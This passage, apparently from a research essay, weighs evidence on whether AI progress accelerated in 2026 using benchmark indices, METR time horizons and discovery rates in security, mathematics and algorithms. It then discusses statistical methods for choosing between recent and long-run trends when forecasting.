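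This limits what loss can show about 2026. If loss began to fall faster when the AECI began to climb faster, training aimed at particular benchmarks would be unlikely to explain both. If loss stayed on its old trend, the extra AECI gains might come from reinforcement learning or from a benchmark effect, and the loss curve wouldn't show which. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. And a company can shift its measured loss by changing how it organizes training or formats the test.

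### The time horizon in November

On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. That doubling time is about half the seven months that METR reported in 2025, and it is natural to read it as further evidence of a speed-up in 2026.

However, the faster rate was already visible at the start of the year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* described METR's January results as growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's January estimates of the doubling time were 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, and the November figure is between them. The time horizon results therefore suggest that progress continued at the pace that followed the 2024 speed-up, with no clear sign of a second speed-up.

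It doesn't rule out a speedup either. At roughly 5 ECI points per doubling, 29 points a year would mean a doubling about every two months. A trend fitted to several years of public models would barely show a change that began in late 2025 and appeared mostly in models that one company did not release.

METR changed its tasks between the February and November measurements, so comparing them means little. The comparison would even suggest a slowdown. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, the figure that surprised Cotra, and the horizon reached 27 hours by November. That is 1.2 doublings in about nine months, or one doubling every eight months.

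Models did poorly on some of METR's new tasks. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether progress on such tasks is speeding up. But the AECI and the time horizon mostly cover work that a computer can check, and faster progress on that work may not extend to choosing what to research.

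### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

If AI is improving faster, people who use it should eventually make discoveries faster too. In August 2026, METR looked for changes in the rate of discovery in software security, mathematics and algorithm design, with January 2026 as a possible breakpoint. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR cautioned that its checks had probably missed some mistakes.

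The number of reported software vulnerabilities rose sharply. The table includes cURL, a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The last column gives the share of the 2026 reports that credit AI in some way.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | 2026 pace relative to 2025 | Credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8.3 times | 42% |
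| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 10.9 times | at least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Chance can't explain increases this large, but greater effort might explain a lot of them. People have spent heavily on searching for vulnerabilities with AI, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview to find and fix them. Some organizations may also have put more money into conventional searches because they feared AI-assisted attacks. The figures count discoveries but not the hours or dollars spent on them, so they can't show how much easier each discovery became.

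The share of cURL reports rated low in severity fell from 7 of 9 in 2025 to 22 of 36 in 2026, so minor bugs don't account for the whole rise. But 12 of the 15 reports that credited AI were rated low. The security company VulnCheck counted 10% more flaws exploited by attackers in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its discovery, so this gap may narrow.

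Mathematics probably sped up too, but the evidence was thinner as of August. Researchers submitted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. But AI also makes papers easier to write, so the number of papers may have grown faster than the number of discoveries. Lists of open problems avoid this difficulty because somebody chose the problems in advance. The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Between the list's revision in December 2025 and August 2026, mathematicians and AI systems settled two more problems and half of another. Two of these three results involved AI.

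At the old rate, about 1.2 solutions would be expected over that period. Even if the half solution is counted as a full one, making three, a total at least that high would occur about 12% of the time with no change in pace, assuming solutions arrive independently. The list is a fair test, but it was too short for anything less than a very large acceleration to show up so soon. METR considered Hilbert's problems and the Millennium Prize Problems too sparse to use. Only one Millennium problem had been solved since 2000, so even a second solution couldn't have established a new rate.

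For algorithms, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, including in 2026, when tested on the same machine against a fixed opponent. AI set a record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, cutting the previous best time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but earlier entrants had made gains of similar size. In nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model quickly, progress became more regular after September 2025. Five improvements were credited to AI, a fairly small share of the total.

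METR found this puzzling because AI systems had done well on several optimization problems in published experiments. Secrecy could partly explain it. AI companies have little reason to publish more efficient ways to train models, and these are the discoveries that would matter most to AI-assisted research. Flaws in widely used software, by contrast, usually become public when the maker fixes them. A difference between the two fields may therefore look larger in the public record than it is.

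The best of these series have long earlier records and don't share the errors of AI benchmarks. Stockfish's record covers 13 years on a fixed scale, so a lasting change in its slope would be easy to see, and a flaw in the AECI or METR's task suite couldn't cause it. The cURL reports don't share those errors either, but a comparison with nine reports in a single year gives little evidence of how much the number normally varies. METR also counted solved Erdős problems, which come from a large collection of open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But it had to guess many of the solution dates from the years of cited papers, and the rate rose in 2024 for reasons it couldn't explain.

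Even a clear rise in discoveries wouldn't prove that models had started to improve faster. Suppose a model's chance of finding a certain kind of flaw follows the same S-shaped curve as a benchmark score, with a steepness of 0.2. A model 14 points below the difficulty of the search would succeed 6% of the time. If models improved by a steady 14 points a year, the next year's model would succeed 50% of the time and, with the same number of attempts, find almost nine times as many flaws. A year later, the success rate would be 94%, and the number of flaws found would slightly less than double.

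## Should a forecast follow the recent trend or the long one?

A forecaster has to pick a rate of progress even when no test can settle whether the pace has changed. People use significance tests to avoid announcing a change that didn't happen, so they keep the old rate until the evidence against it is strong. A forecaster tries to come as close as possible to the next values and has no reason to favor the old rate by default. A recent trend can therefore be worth using before anyone has shown that it differs from the old one.

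Even a proven change in pace can be a poor basis for a forecast, because the new rate may still be uncertain. Suppose the ECI scores of five releases over six months rise at 23 points a year, compared with the old rate of 14.2. If errors are independent, the standard error is 2.9 points a year, so the difference is three standard errors and the change is well established. But the 95% interval for the new rate still runs from about 17 to 29 points a year. Over two years, that produces a 23-point range in the forecast, equal to more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

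The choice of trend matters little when forecasting the next few months. Rates of 14.2 and 18.9 points a year give forecasts that differ by only 2 points after five months, which is about the error in a single score. After three years, the forecasts differ by 14 points.

### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that even when the date of a change in pace is known, it is often better to keep some data from before it. Old data bias the estimate toward the old rate, but they also help average out the noise.

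In the simplest case, a quantity varies around one average before the break and another after it, with the same amount of noise. The expected squared error in forecasting its next value is

σ² × (1 + a²d² + 1/n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of observations in the window, a is the share of them from before the break, and d is the size of the change divided by σ. The 1 is the noise in the next value itself, which no choice of window can reduce. The term a²d² is the squared bias from old data, and 1/n is the error from having a limited sample. With n₂ observations since the break, the error is smallest when

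a = 1 / (2n₂d²)

If a forecaster needs more old data than is available, they should use all of it. Old data is most useful when the change is small or recent.

For example, suppose the observations are the gains from one record to the next on an index. The average gain rises from 2 points to 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and there have been four gains since the change. Then d is 0.67, and the best share of old data is 28%, or about two old gains alongside the four new ones.

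| Old gains included | Squared bias, a²d² | Sampling error, 1/n | Typical error in the estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 points |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.70 points |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.73 points |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.84 points |

The best window is only slightly better than using the new gains alone. The formula is more useful for comparing a forecast that uses all the old data with one that uses none. Using all of it gives a smaller error whenever the true change is smaller than one standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. With 12 old gains and four new ones, that standard error is 0.87 points. So if the pace rose by less than 43%, a forecaster who never noticed the change would do better than one who knew its exact date and used only newer data.

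Noise makes the measured change in pace larger, on average, than the true change, which nobody can observe. Allowing for that, a forecaster who must choose between the recent rate and the long-run rate should switch to the recent one when they differ by about 1.4 standard errors, rather than the 2 or so that the usual significance test requires.

The date of the change is usually unknown too. Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations of several kinds of break, including some with 100 observations and a break after the 75th. When one variable's effect on another changed slightly, estimating the break date and discarding earlier data reduced the squared forecast error by 14% compared with using all the data. Averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths, which doesn't require dating the break, reduced it by 21%. For a larger change, dating the break reduced the error by 60% and averaging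 reduced it by 44%. When there was no break, the two methods increased the error by only 2% and 3%.

A subtle speed-up is therefore a reason to average across windows. Fitting the ECI trend to June 2026 from nine different starting records gives slopes of 13.9 to 18.3 points a year, with an average of 15.8. A forecaster could use that average without deciding when, or whether, the pace changed. Pesaran and Timmermann also suggest at least two or three observations for each coefficient, which means at least four to six releases for a straight line.

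### Blending the two rates

Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, keep all the data but give each period between breaks its own weight, and they report smaller errors in simulations. A forecaster with only two estimated rates can do something similar:

forecast rate = w × recent rate + (1 − w) × old rate

If the two estimates have independent errors, the best weight is

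w = (s₁² + δ²) / (s₁² + s₂² + δ²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the old and recent rates, and δ is the typical size of change that the forecaster expected before seeing the recent data.

Suppose the recent rate is 20 points a year with a standard error of 2.9, and the old rate is 14.2 with a standard error of 0.63. A forecaster who had given a 20% chance to a 50% speed-up, or 7.1 points a year, would set δ² to 0.2 × 7.1², or about 10. She would then give the recent rate a weight of 0.56 and forecast 17.4 points a year. A forecaster who had given the speed-up only a 2% chance would use a weight of 0.14 and forecast 15.0. If shocks persist fully, both rates are much less certain, and the first forecaster's weight on the recent rate falls to 0.34.

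### Letting a trend fade

A damped trend starts at the recent rate and gradually flattens. The forecast for h periods ahead is

level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.8, the first period adds 80% of the recent trend, the fifth adds 33%, and the total gain never exceeds four periods' worth. With φ at 1, the formula gives an ordinary straight line.

In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition and found that it gave more accurate forecasts than extending a straight line, especially far ahead. Their *Why the damped trend works* (2009) used the 3,003 series of a later competition, the M3, mostly annual, quarterly and monthly business and economic data. Some damping fit the past data best in 84% of the series, or 70% with a different way of choosing starting values. The average forecast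 error was about 13.6%. The paper also quotes a review that called the damped trend a benchmark "for all others to beat."

In the model behind Gardner and McKenzie's method, φ is the chance that the current trend continues from one period to the next. A forecaster who thinks a fast phase has a 10% chance of ending each quarter would set φ to 0.9.

I would not expect these results to carry over to AI unchanged.

 

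Trends in sales and prices often level off, but Farmer and Lafond found that technology trends lasted long enough for forecasts to keep improving as they used more past data. For AI, it makes more sense to let only the excess over the long-run rate fade, rather than the whole trend. Suppose the time horizon has recently doubled every four months, or 3 times a year, against a long-run rate of 1.7 times a year. If the excess halves each year, the horizon doubles 4.8 times in two years, compared with 3.4 times under the long trend alone and 6 times under the recent one.

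### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6

METR's data let us test the two trends in hindsight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. A month later, METR published its seven-month doubling time, along with tentative evidence that the recent pace was faster. The table projects the horizon forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet using doubling times of seven and four months, and compares the results with METR's estimates on the newer set of tasks.

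| Model | Months later | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.7 | 71 minutes | 80 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 102 minutes | 153 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours |

The four-month trend came closer every time, but it was still too low. The easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain this, because the test starts at an hour.

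But every forecast starts from the same model, so these are not four separate successes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its 95% interval, the seven-month trend would have come closer for the first three models. The starting date also matters. A forecaster who started from GPT-5 in August 2025 would have predicted 5.1 hours for Opus 4.5 with the seven-month trend and 6.6 hours with the four-month trend. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 5.3 hours, closer to the seven-month forecast.

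CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* argues against the long trend using METR's older estimates, which put o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ahead of the seven-month curve. But they were only one to three months ahead. A single jump could produce a steady lead of that size, whereas a faster trend would make the lead grow.

The outcome for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. Measured in doublings, its interval is three times as wide as the gap between the two forecasts. Even the low end of the interval, 5.3 hours, is closer to the four-month forecast than to the seven-month one, but this comparison ignores the error in the starting point. When that error is included, the typical error is about one doubling, and the result favors the four-month trend by about 5 to 1. With private tasks only, METR's estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes almost exactly matches the four-month forecast,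 but the odds fall to 2 to 1 because the seven-month forecast misses by less than it does with all tasks.

A good rule also has to work when the recent trend is slow. By early 2024, GPT-4 had held the ECI record for nearly a year. Someone following the recent trend then would have forecast almost no progress, just before a period of rapid gains. A fair comparison would apply both the recent-trend and long-trend rules at every past date, including early 2024.

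### Cotra's forecast and revision

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year blended the two trends. The longest published horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra raised the long-run trend's figure because the recent pace might have been faster. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast puts about 30% of the weight on a four-month doubling time and 70% on a seven-month one.

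The forecast was also close to METR's trend for models since 2023, which then implied 26 hours. Two weeks later, METR changed its tasks, and the same calculation gave 45 hours, though no new model had come out.

After the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally and relied partly on the results behind it. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

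The revision combined a higher starting level with a faster pace. Starting from 12 hours in February, a seven-month doubling time gives 35 hours by the end of December, a four-month doubling time gives 78, and reaching 100 requires a doubling every three and a half months. A forecaster who accepted the new level but kept the old pace would have raised the forecast by about half. If the true horizon in February was only 5.3 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives 15 hours by the end of December.

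Cotra had another reason to expect very long horizons, which was that people can divide most year-long projects into shorter pieces. An AI system that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to work through much larger projects, and the horizon could grow faster than exponentially without a matching rise in ability on each piece. A colleague suggested measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would take.

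In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original median of 24 and far below the revised guess. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the result can't show which forecast was better, but it is a reason not to discard a blended forecast because of one surprising model.

Other forecasters also moved toward the recent trend. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of its forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Their reasons included METR's new tasks and the results for new models. These reasons overlap because those results came from the new tasks. Over three years, a doubling time of 4 months instead of 5.5 makes the forecast horizon more than five times as long.

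### The slowdown that forecasters expected

Some forecasters accepted that progress had sped up but expected the faster pace to fade. A forum post from early 2026 attributed the speedup to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which would have to slow once such training used a large share of companies' computing power. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027, but allowed that AI-assisted research might speed progress up instead.

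Even on this account, the gains would remain. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons would be about ten times as long as under the old trend, or two years ahead of it. The right forecast would start from the new level and rise at the old rate.

A commenter on the post thought the slowdown had already begun because METR's 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their old slope after o3. This is weak evidence because the choice of success curve alone can double a recent model's 80% horizon.

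Later time horizons don't show a return to seven-month doublings, but they are a poor test of whether one has happened. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's trend for models since 2023 had a doubling time of about 129 days as of October 2026, almost the same as in January. Because the trend covers several years, a recent slowdown would barely change it. If the pace had returned to seven-month doublings for the last quarter of that period, the fitted doubling time would have risen only from 131 days to about 139.

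The ECI provides stronger evidence against a slowdown in 2026. At 5 points per doubling, a seven-month doubling time corresponds to about 9 points a year. The record rose 21 points, from 153 in November 2025 to 174 a year later. Even if Claude Fable 5.2 had scored only 168, which is on the old trend line, the gain would have been 15 points. The predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

### Committing before the next release

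Forecasters can avoid many of these disputes by writing down their rules before the next result is known:

1. Choose the metric, including its version, the success rate and which models count. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that 80% horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon for its own internal work. A forecast can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.
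2. Set the windows for the long and recent trends, with a minimum number of releases for each. Don't move a starting date after seeing a new score.
3. Choose the weight on each trend, or the difference at which to switch from one to the other.
4. Publish a forecast under each trend for the same dates, with a margin of error.
5. State which results would favor each forecast and which would be too close to call.

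For example, here are three forecasts for the ECI, starting in November 2026. The first continues the old line, which stood at 168 that month and rises 14.2 points a year. The other two start from Fable 5.2's score of 174, one rising at the old pace and the other at 21 points a year.

| Forecast | Record set around June 1, 2027 | Record set in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Old line | 176 | 182 |
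| New level, old pace | 182 | 188 |
| New level, faster pace | 186 | 195 |

A record below 179 in June would favor the old line over both a faster pace and a one-time jump. A record of 186 would favor the faster pace over the one-time jump by only about 3 to 1, assuming independent errors of 1.8 points in the starting and final scores. A record of 195 by November would favor the faster pace by about 35 to 1. If Epoch AI changes the index in the meantime, the forecaster should recalculate all three forecasts from the older models' revised scores, using the same windows and weights, before looking at the new record.
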